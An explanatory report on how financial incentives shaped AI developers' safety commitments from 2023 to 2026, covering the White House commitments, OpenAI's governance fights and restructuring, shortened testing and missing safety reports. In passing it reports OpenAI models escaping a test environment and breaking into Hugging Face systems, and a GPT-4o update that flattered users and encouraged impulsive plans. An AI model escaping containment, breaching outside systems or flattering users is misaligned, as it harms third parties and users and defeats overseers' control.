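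In the Armstrong model, a belief like this makes a race more dangerous by widening the gap between winning and losing. Anthropic itself warned in *Core views*, published that March, that competitive races could lead companies to deploy untrustworthy systems. The two positions are compatible, since people who expect a race may want a careful company to win it. But anyone who invested because of the prediction had a strong reason to oppose a delay that might leave Anthropic behind.

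Anthropic was trying to raise money, so it had an interest in making the opportunity sound large and urgent. Its own history is evidence against the prediction. According to Daily Sabah, Anthropic caught up with OpenAI in about three years, so OpenAI's lead in 2023 was not permanent. But it is too early to rule out that one of the leaders of 2026 will pull away.

### Why companies made so many promises

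In late March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and industry leaders signed a public letter asking all AI laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. A joint pause would have kept a careful company from losing ground to the others, but none of the leading developers paused. Musk signed the letter about two weeks after registering his own AI company, xAI. A pause would have given a new company time to catch up, so a call for caution could also have a financial motive.

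Companies were more willing to make promises that let them keep working. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test models before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased models from theft, and report what their models could and could not do.

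The July version applied only to models more powerful overall than any already on the market (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). The seven companies therefore did not have to change anything they were selling. The White House set no penalties and created no way to check compliance.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries agreed to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for unacceptable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. This promise could be expensive to keep, but each company would set its own thresholds, and no government could enforce it.

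Real concern explains part of this. In March 2023, before the pause letter and the White House commitments, Anthropic wrote that it planned to promise not to develop models beyond a certain level of capability unless it could meet safety standards. In May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Companies seldom describe their own products as this dangerous, although the comparison also makes the technology sound powerful.

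Companies also had reputations to protect. Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT at the end of March, and a few days later President Biden said that technology companies had a responsibility to make sure their products were safe before releasing them. Researchers at CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, use the term "costly signals" for promises and actions that are credible because backing out would harm whoever made them. A public promise can be such a signal, but breaking a vague one that nobody monitors may do a company very little harm.

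Promises could also influence future laws. The White House commitments were to last until regulations on the same issues took effect, so signing them gave a company a chance to shape those regulations and gave lawmakers a reason to wait. Critics accused Anthropic of seeking rules that would favor large companies, which Amodei denied. Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that the government should license the most powerful models. A month later, TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken parts of its AI law. OpenAI seems to have preferred rules for future models to rules for those it was already selling, and the White House commitments of July likewise applied to future models rather than those already on sale.

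### How well companies kept the White House promises

All three motives favored signing, so what companies did afterwards is more informative than their signatures. Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and scored all 16 companies using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every item and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The two would have agreed on about 50% if each had awarded half of the points at random, so the scoring involved a good deal of judgment.

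The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Amazon and Meta each scored 67%. Apple came last with 13%, although it had the least time to comply. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September 2023.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the trained parameters that a thief would need to copy a model. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and only Anthropic disclosed a program to detect threats from its own staff. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but the company scores they describe fit only 17%. The next lowest average was 34%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology, and only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for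 sharing information with the government.

Every company reported what its models could do. Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, since reporting capabilities also helps to sell the models. Companies averaged 92% on labeling AI-generated sound and images, but half of them got full marks automatically because they made no models that generate either. The other half averaged 84%.

A company could score low without breaking its promise, because most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and describing security in detail may help thieves. The study also did not compare companies' behavior before and after they signed, so even a high score does not prove that the commitments changed what a company did. Wealth alone does not explain the scores, since Apple was one of the richest companies in the group. The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier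 Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models. They had the most to gain from a reputation for safety, but the White House had also written the commitments with companies like them in mind.

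## 2023 to 2026: who controls OpenAI

Nobody could enforce the promises that developers made to the White House in 2023, but OpenAI's nonprofit board could in principle hold the company to its own promises. The board controlled the business, owed its duty to humanity rather than to investors, and could dismiss the chief executive. It dismissed Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, but he returned to the job less than five days later.

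### Why the board dismissed Altman

Four of the six board members voted to remove Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at CSET. The last three did not work for OpenAI and held no shares in it. In its announcement, OpenAI (2023) wrote that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Emmett Shear, who became interim chief executive two days later, wrote that the board had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety.

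Most of the detail came out later. In a 2024 podcast, Toner said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had given directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. Several of the people involved testified in 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Toner described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, Newsday reports, and Sutskever confirmed writing the board a memo about a "consistent pattern of lying". Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman answered that there had been misunderstandings and that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v.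 Altman live updates*.

The board was therefore not trying to stop a particular release or turn down a particular investment, but directors who doubt what the chief executive tells them cannot judge whether a model is ready. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that McCauley testified that the directors increasingly doubted they were really overseeing the for-profit company, as the stakes for AI safety were about to rise.

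### The staff letter and the $86 billion share sale

When the board acted, investors led by Thrive Capital were preparing to buy shares from OpenAI's employees at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, roughly three times the valuation under discussion in January. The sale was a rare chance for employees to turn shares in a private company into cash, and the dismissal put it in doubt.

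On November 20, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, to run a new AI laboratory. Microsoft's chief technology officer offered jobs at matching pay to anyone at OpenAI who wanted to join them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever signed it too, and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. Microsoft also ran the computers that OpenAI depended on, and Semafor reported that Microsoft had so far provided only a fraction of the $10 billion it had promised.

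Late on November 21, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats, while D'Angelo kept his. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined the board. The share sale went ahead early in 2024.

Some employees probably signed to protect their shares, but the signatures alone are not enough to distinguish that motive from loyalty to Altman, pressure from colleagues or anger at the board. Microsoft's offer of matching pay would also have reduced any financial loss from leaving. According to a news report reposted by Sarkari Forms, former employee Rosie Campbell told the jury that she had supported Altman's return because she feared OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety.

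The board also handled the dismissal badly. It told Microsoft only minutes before the public, appointed two interim chief executives in three days, and would not give its evidence even to OpenAI's senior managers. The employees complained about this in their letter, and said directors had told managers that destroying the company "would be consistent with the mission". That statement was unlikely to win over people whose work and savings were in the company, though it may have been a defensible reading of the Charter.

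The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, in March 2024. The firm found that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down, and that the board had not removed him over concerns about product safety or OpenAI's finances. It concluded that his conduct did not require removal. Altman then rejoined the board.

The directors might have kept some of the staff on their side with a better explanation, but the company's researchers could still have left within days to work for the firm that already supplied its computers. DeepMind's founders had similar power over Google, but OpenAI's staff used theirs against the board, which was supposed to protect the mission. The money made the staff's threat believable because it gave them somewhere to go, though it didn't cause the dismissal and may not have been the main reason that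 most people signed.

### Exit agreements and the right to warn

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from ever criticizing the company or revealing that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity (shares or similar rights they had already earned). OpenAI could also exclude them from future share sales, which would have left them with equity they could not easily sell. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left over safety concerns, refused to sign even though the equity at stake was about 85% of his family's net worth.

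Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision, and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to cancel equity. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released most of them from the promise not to criticize the company.

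The agreements could keep former employees silent even if no one enforced them, since speaking out could cost some of them most of what they owned. Their silence while the agreements were in force was therefore poor evidence that they had no concerns.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, 11 of them from OpenAI, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and that special corporate structures were not enough to change this. Whistleblower laws mostly cover illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried the signers involved nothing illegal. The signers asked companies to drop agreements that bar criticism of the company, set up an anonymous way to report concerns to boards and regulators, support open criticism,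 and not punish staff who went public after other channels had failed. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline.

### Investors set a deadline

OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 at a valuation of $157 billion. According to press reports, the investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. In December it proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit would receive shares and spend its wealth on causes such as health care and education, but would no longer oversee the business.

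Opponents argued that the public would lose the protection promised in return for OpenAI's charitable status. In April 2025, a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI replied that the petition rested on "serious misconceptions". Former employees, some of whom had kept quiet until OpenAI dropped the exit agreements, also campaigned against the plan. Musk and a group of investors had offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets in February. The board refused, but the offer made it harder for OpenAI to assign a low value to the nonprofit's interest.

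The attorneys general of California and Delaware had power over the restructuring plan because they supervise charities in the states where OpenAI operates and is incorporated. In May 2025, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. In the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Attorney General Kathy Jennings credits this change to pressure from her office and California's. Both offices let a revised plan go ahead in October. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, had made $22.5 billion of funding conditional on the restructuring, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025).

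Financial incentives explain why OpenAI restructured and why it hurried, but not why the nonprofit kept control, since the original plan would have suited investors better. SoftBank invested anyway. Investors may have cared more about removing the limit on their returns than about formal control, or they may have expected the nonprofit to use its control rarely.

### What replaced the profit cap

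When the restructuring closed, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. All of these shareholders now have ordinary shares, with no limit on what they can earn. The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, which would require growth of about 17% a year.

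The effect on the nonprofit depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old caps would have let investors and employees collect $500 billion before the rest went to the nonprofit:

| Total that OpenAI pays to all owners | Nonprofit's share under the old cap | Foundation's 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | $0 | $104 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.5 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

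The example leaves out the warrant, the nonprofit's own capped stake and any shares that OpenAI issues later. It shows that the nonprofit gave up most of the extreme profits that the cap was meant to capture, in exchange for a large fortune if OpenAI has ordinary commercial success. Investors' incentives changed in the opposite way, because they now gain from every extra dollar even if OpenAI builds AGI.

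EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the Foundation's shares and rights to shares were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and that its grants that year totaled about $41 million. The Foundation has since announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over a year. Most of its wealth is still OpenAI stock, so although it is supposed to put safety before profit, it would lose a great deal if the share price fell.

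### What the attorneys general required

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the main conditions, and Delaware's are nearly the same:

- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- A Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board can require safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
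- The committee's chair, and within a year one more director, must sit on the Foundation's board but not the company's.
- The company must publish the Charter and report every year on its progress toward the mission.

The second condition is stricter than the usual duty of directors at a public benefit corporation, who weigh its purpose against shareholders' returns. If an early release would earn an extra $1 billion, the condition would require OpenAI's directors to ignore that money in their decision.

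The rule is hard to enforce, however, because a director can justify considering money as a means to the mission. A director who sincerely believed the Charter's claim that OpenAI has to stay at the cutting edge could approve a risky release to keep it there, without considering shareholders. OpenAI also hasn't published its definition of a safety or security question.

### The end of the AGI clause

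Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology originally stopped at AGI, and Fortune (2025) notes that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached that point. This gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft a reason to resist.

OpenAI and Microsoft had reportedly agreed on a narrower test for AGI in 2023. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes press reports that AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. If so, the clause could not have cut Microsoft off until OpenAI was able to pay those investors in full, even though it seemed to put humanity's interest before investors'.

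| Period | Who decided that OpenAI had reached AGI | What depended on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 2025 | OpenAI | Microsoft's rights to later technology |
| October 2025 to April 2026 | OpenAI, with an independent panel to verify it | Microsoft's exclusive rights, payments to Microsoft and access to research methods |
| Since April 2026 | No decision needed for the main terms | Neither payments nor the license to models and products |

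OpenAI (2025) announced that under the October terms, Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any that counted as AGI, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. In April 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that its license would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own sales of OpenAI models. That share had been 20%, according to The Decoder.

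The new terms remove a financial reason to argue about AGI. They also require OpenAI to license a model to Microsoft however capable it is, subject to safety limits that the companies mentioned in October but did not describe.

### Musk v. Altman

Musk accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of "stealing a charity", and Microsoft of helping them. He asked the court to return more than $130 billion to the nonprofit, remove Altman and Brockman, and undo the restructuring (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*). On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, California, a jury took about 90 minutes to find that he had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims. Musk promised to appeal.

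Because the case was decided on timing, neither the jury nor the judge ruled on whether OpenAI had broken a promise to remain a charity. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that two law professors testified in OpenAI's defense that they saw no problem with its for-profit company, which had created a great deal of value for the nonprofit.

The trial evidence reflected poorly on both sides. In a private diary entry from 2017, Brockman asked himself what it would take financially to get to $1 billion. The entry is consistent with what he and Sutskever admitted to Musk by email that year. But the email also put OpenAI's funding at risk, so the two documents don't show that Brockman cared only about money.

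Altman has said he holds no direct stake in OpenAI, but court filings showed he had more than $2 billion in companies that do business with it, according to the critics' website *OpenAI Report Card*. He could therefore gain from OpenAI's growth and its choice of suppliers.

Musk presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission. Altman testified that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI, control it, and pass that control to his children, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The court also saw messages in which Musk and Mark Zuckerberg discussed buying OpenAI together. Musk was running xAI by the time he sued, and OpenAI called the case an attempt to sabotage a competitor. His financial interest makes him a poor witness to what a disinterested founder would have wanted, though his accusation may still be true.

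### How the nonprofit has used its powers

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in October 2025, saying he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). OpenAI's chair, Taylor (2025), argues in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit remains in control and now has a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives. Jennings defends the agreement, saying it makes safety the first priority.

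The trial produced the best evidence so far on this disagreement. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified that the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model, and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. He said that nobody had pushed back. His testimony counts against the claim that the committee exists only on paper, but it leaves open which models were delayed, for how long, and how much revenue OpenAI lost. Those details matter because a short delay to a minor product would test the committee's authority much less than holding back a flagship model while a rival launched.

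Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the original restructuring, welcomed that testimony but argued that the committee lacks the means to do its job. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. At the trial, Taylor called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The committee is overseeing the investigation, but OpenAI has not said whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs.

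The two boards also consist of nearly the same people. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a researcher who once led OpenAI's work on making AI follow human intentions, as the second director to serve only on its own board. He also joined the safety committee. The other nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. They owe duties to shareholders on most business questions but are supposed to disregard those duties on safety questions.

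The Foundation has appointed directors to the company's board, but it has not publicly removed one or blocked a major transaction. Its power over the company comes from a special class of shares, which its own board can give up. Under the agreement with California, it would have to give the attorney general 21 days' notice before doing so. OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to confirm that the Foundation's powers, and the committee's right to stop a release, will remain in place after the sale.

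## Testing time, safety budgets and missing safety reports, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's safety committee needs a reason to hold back a model, and finding one takes staff, compute and time before the launch. From 2024 on, employees and outside testers accused developers of cutting back on all three. Most of the accusations concern OpenAI, but it also had the most widely used models and unusually many former employees willing to talk to reporters, so the number of accusations does not prove that it cut back the most.

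### From months to days

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent about six months testing and adjusting it before releasing it in March 2023. OpenAI lost little by waiting, because no rival sold a comparable model and ChatGPT was attracting users with an older one.

GPT-4o, a faster model that could also handle speech and images, got far less testing time. OpenAI launched it on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July the Washington Post reported that the team that tested for catastrophic risks had finished its work in one week to meet the launch date. One person told the paper that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. A member of the testing team said the tests were sufficient but that the company was rethinking its approach. OpenAI said it "didn't cut corners" but that the launch had been stressful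 for its teams.

By April 2025, some testers had less than a week to test OpenAI's models, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, which relays a Financial Times investigation. One tester said this was a time to be more cautious, not less. The Financial Times spoke to eight people familiar with the tests and reported that OpenAI was also putting less time and fewer resources into reducing risks, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it tested its models thoroughly, especially for catastrophic risks.

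Automation partly makes up for shorter testing periods. If a model gives a dangerous reply in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, a team that reads 1,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of seeing one. Running 30,000 with a program raises that chance to about 95% and may take only one night. A week of testing in 2025 could therefore cover more conversations than six months in 2022.

An automated test checks only for things that somebody has thought of and knows how to score. A GPT-4 tester told the Financial Times that some of the model's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. Skilled people may need weeks to bring out such abilities by trying different instructions, tools and extra training. METR wrote that it had tested OpenAI's o3 model for a relatively short time before its release in April 2025, and that more effort would probably have revealed better performance.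 Trials of how much a model helps novices in a laboratory are also slow, because the novices work at human speed. If testers find a problem in the last few days before release, developers have little time to fix it.

None of these reports identifies a disaster that longer testing would have prevented. GPT-4o was also a smaller advance than GPT-4, so it may have needed less testing. In 2024, leaders set the launch date before testing started. This is more worrying than the number of days spent testing, because testers who want more time then have to ask the company to miss its launch date.

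### The 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". That compute was potentially worth more than $1 billion. Leike later told the New Yorker that the team had been "a pretty effective retention tool" for researchers.

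*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team who said it never got close to the promised 20%. Executives routinely rejected its requests for extra chips. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team had received about 1–2% of OpenAI's compute, on the company's oldest hardware. Researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping better chips for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. The magazine also reported that when Leike complained, Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, told him the commitment had never been realistic.

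OpenAI never explained how to calculate the 20%. One of Kahn's sources said the team did not know whether to expect 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1–2% for three years and the rest in the fourth. Under the last reading, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise in 2024. The pledge also covered only the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If that was 100 units, the team was due 20. If OpenAI had 1,000 units by the fourth year, it could have provided all 20 at once with only 2% of its compute. The promise would have become easier to keep as OpenAI grew, but the team wanted chips in 2023 and 2024, when they were scarce.

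Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company then disbanded their team of about 25 people, which had worked on preventing rogue AI. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time", according to his statement in Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. By August, nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left, a former researcher told Goldman (2024) in *Exodus at OpenAI*.

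Altman and Brockman replied to Leike that OpenAI needed to "keep elevating" its safety work, with more emphasis on testing models under development than on theories about future ones. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI said it had moved the team's researchers into its wider research division. This could be an improvement, since safety researchers who work alongside a model's builders can influence it sooner. But outsiders no longer had a single team whose compute they could compare with the pledge.

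Five of Kahn's sources said the team's compute shortage got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, when the team lost the support of Sutskever, the only person with enough influence to get it more compute. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. The first account suggests that internal politics made the shortage worse, but the second fits a simpler explanation, that OpenAI had more profitable uses for the chips. Both could be true. In either case, the team had to compete for compute in OpenAI's quarterly budget despite the public promise.

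### What Anthropic's 6% measures

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety, according to Soni's Reuters report *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. For research that AI carried out, the share was 12%. Safety work included testing models and studying how they work internally, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026).

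The OpenAI and Anthropic percentages can't be compared directly because they refer to different totals. OpenAI's pledge was a share of all the compute it had secured by a certain date, including chips that served customers, while Anthropic's figure is a share of its research compute. If a company used half of its compute for research, 6% of that half would be 3% of the whole. The figures therefore don't establish that Anthropic devotes less than a third of the share OpenAI promised, or at least three times the share OpenAI delivered.

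The two companies also counted different work over different periods. OpenAI's pledge covered one long-term research program over four years. Anthropic included tests of its current models and measured a single week that it chose itself.

Anthropic considers its figure conservative because it counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally. It also warns that compute measures safety investment imperfectly, since some safety research depends more on human expertise, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A developer could therefore double its safety staff without changing this percentage much.

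Developers have not agreed on a standard way to separate safety work from capability work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a definition for laws or agreements that would limit compute for improving AI. They would rather count too much as capability work than too little, partly because companies might otherwise relabel their research to escape the limit. Companies would also be tempted to relabel research if customers or regulators began to reward a high share of safety work.

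Anthropic's figure is still useful as a baseline because the company plans to report it regularly and let outside evaluators monitor it. Anthropic also wrote in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its numbers to shift if developers coordinated to slow down, which suggests that competition affects how it uses its compute now.

### Models released before their safety reports

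Developers usually describe a model's tests, risks and limits in a document called a system card or model card. OpenAI and Google had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would publish reports on significant new models. xAI did not join those commitments, but in Seoul in 2024 it agreed to be open about how it handled severe risks. All three companies later released important models without a report:

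| Model | Release | Safety report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | May 13, 2024 | August 8, 2024 | 87 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | March 25, 2025 | April 16, 2025 | 22 days |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | April 14, 2025 | No separate report | – |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 9, 2025 | August 20, 2025 | 42 days |

OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 did not need its own safety report because it was not a frontier model. The White House commitments probably did not cover it, because stronger models, including OpenAI's own reasoning models, were already on sale. But GPT-4.1 was better at programming than GPT-4o, and developers could build it into their own products from its release. In May 2025 OpenAI published a web page with safety test results for its models, including GPT-4.1.

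Google could not easily use the same defense, since it called Gemini 2.5 Pro its most intelligent model. It said the release was experimental and that a model card would follow when the model became generally available. Yet Google had offered the model to paying subscribers immediately and to everyone else within days. If a company can call a release experimental, it can gain users before it publishes the report. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was keeping them.

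Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticized xAI for releasing Grok 4 without a safety report. They worked for xAI's competitors, but anyone could check that the report was missing. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. Outsiders could not examine that claim until xAI published the results six weeks later, when customers were already using the model.

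A plausible explanation for the missing reports is that the tests or the write-up were not ready and the company did not want to delay the launch. Saving money was probably not the reason, because writing a report costs very little compared with training a model. Since January 2026, a California law has required frontier developers to publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model.

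In its July 2026 ratings, the Future of Life Institute used evidence up to early June. These are the grades for the three companies in the table above and for Anthropic, which had the highest overall grade:

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | B- |
| xAI | F | D- | D |

OpenAI's overall grade had fallen from C+ the previous winter, and xAI's from D. OpenAI nevertheless came first in risk assessment because it ran a broad set of tests and worked with outside testers. This is consistent with the complaints about short tests, because a company can test for many dangers and still spend too little time on each. At xAI, the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and no procedure linking dangerous test results to release decisions.

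The grades are averages of seven experts' judgments, and the institute campaigns for stricter control of AI. Anthropic and OpenAI depended heavily on investors' money, yet they scored much higher than the long-profitable Meta (D+) and Alibaba Cloud (D-). The grades therefore do not support a simple theory that financial pressure makes companies careless.

### The update that flattered users

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users much more and encourage their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail why the company released the update.

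OpenAI refines its models partly by scoring their answers and training them to produce more of those that score well. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, and people sometimes prefer answers that tell them they are right. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had kept flattery in check.

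The update did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it early seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for flattery, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI released the update because of the good results, despite the testers' concerns, and later said this was "the wrong call".

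OpenAI changed GPT‑4o's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the update clearly violated the company's written rules for its models. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A change that seriously harmed only 1 in 10,000 of them would harm 50,000 people. OpenAI promised to block future launches over problems like deception or an unsuitable personality, even if users liked the model in tests.

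People who enjoy a chatbot are more likely to keep paying for it, so training a model to please them can serve the company's financial interests even if nobody decides to put revenue ahead of safety. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone knowingly did. The quick rollback shows that users will object to obvious flattery, but they are less likely to complain about a milder form that they enjoy and barely notice.

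OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it did not judge ChatGPT by how much time people spent on it, though it did track whether they came back. That month it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, a less flattering model, and many users protested. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers and kept it in ChatGPT until February 2026. The New York Times reported that in October 2025 Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, warned staff that the safer model was not connecting with users and that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. The company aimed to have 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Turley's warning is stronger evidence of commercial pressure than the April update, because it was internal and explicitly linked a safer model to weaker demand. OpenAI has since introduced advertising in ChatGPT, which gives it another reason to want users to return.

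The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to make users emotionally dependent on it, and that it rushed the model's safety tests in 2024 to launch ahead of Google. Their son died two weeks before the flattering update, so it could not have contributed to his death. OpenAI denied responsibility in its court response in November. It argued that Adam had shown signs of suicidal thinking long before he used ChatGPT, that he had got around its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

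That month seven more lawsuits accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o too early, four of them over suicides. The Future of Life Institute reports that by mid-2026 OpenAI and Google both faced a growing number of claims that their chatbots had encouraged or affirmed self-harm by users who later died. To show that the short tests contributed to a death, a family would need evidence that longer tests would have found the problem and that OpenAI would have fixed it.

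Liability should deter harms on this scale, because OpenAI could afford to pay damages for them. But the Raine family sued 15 months after OpenAI launched GPT-4o, and the company had been earning money from the model throughout.

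## Open weights as a business decision, 2023 to 2026

When an update made ChatGPT flatter users, OpenAI could withdraw it within days because ChatGPT runs on computers that OpenAI controls. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the trained parameters, gives up that option and lets other companies run the model and charge for it. Meta, DeepSeek, Moonshot and several others have nevertheless published models that cost millions of dollars to train, and sometimes far more.

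### Why a company would give a model away

A company deciding whether to publish a model has already paid for the training, so the decision depends on what it would lose and gain from then on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company sells access to its model for $1 billion a year and would lose half of that to cheaper hosts if it published the weights. Outside programmers would improve the model in ways worth $50 million a year. Publishing would therefore cost the company $450 million a year. A social network with an identical model and no sales of access would gain $50 million a year.

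Meta runs social networks, and Zuckerberg said in 2024 that releasing its Llama models did not undercut its revenue as it would for companies that sell access to their models (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*). A cloud company can also profit from a free model, because customers rent its computers to run the model. A chip maker gains if free models lead people to use more AI, and Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, publishes its own models.

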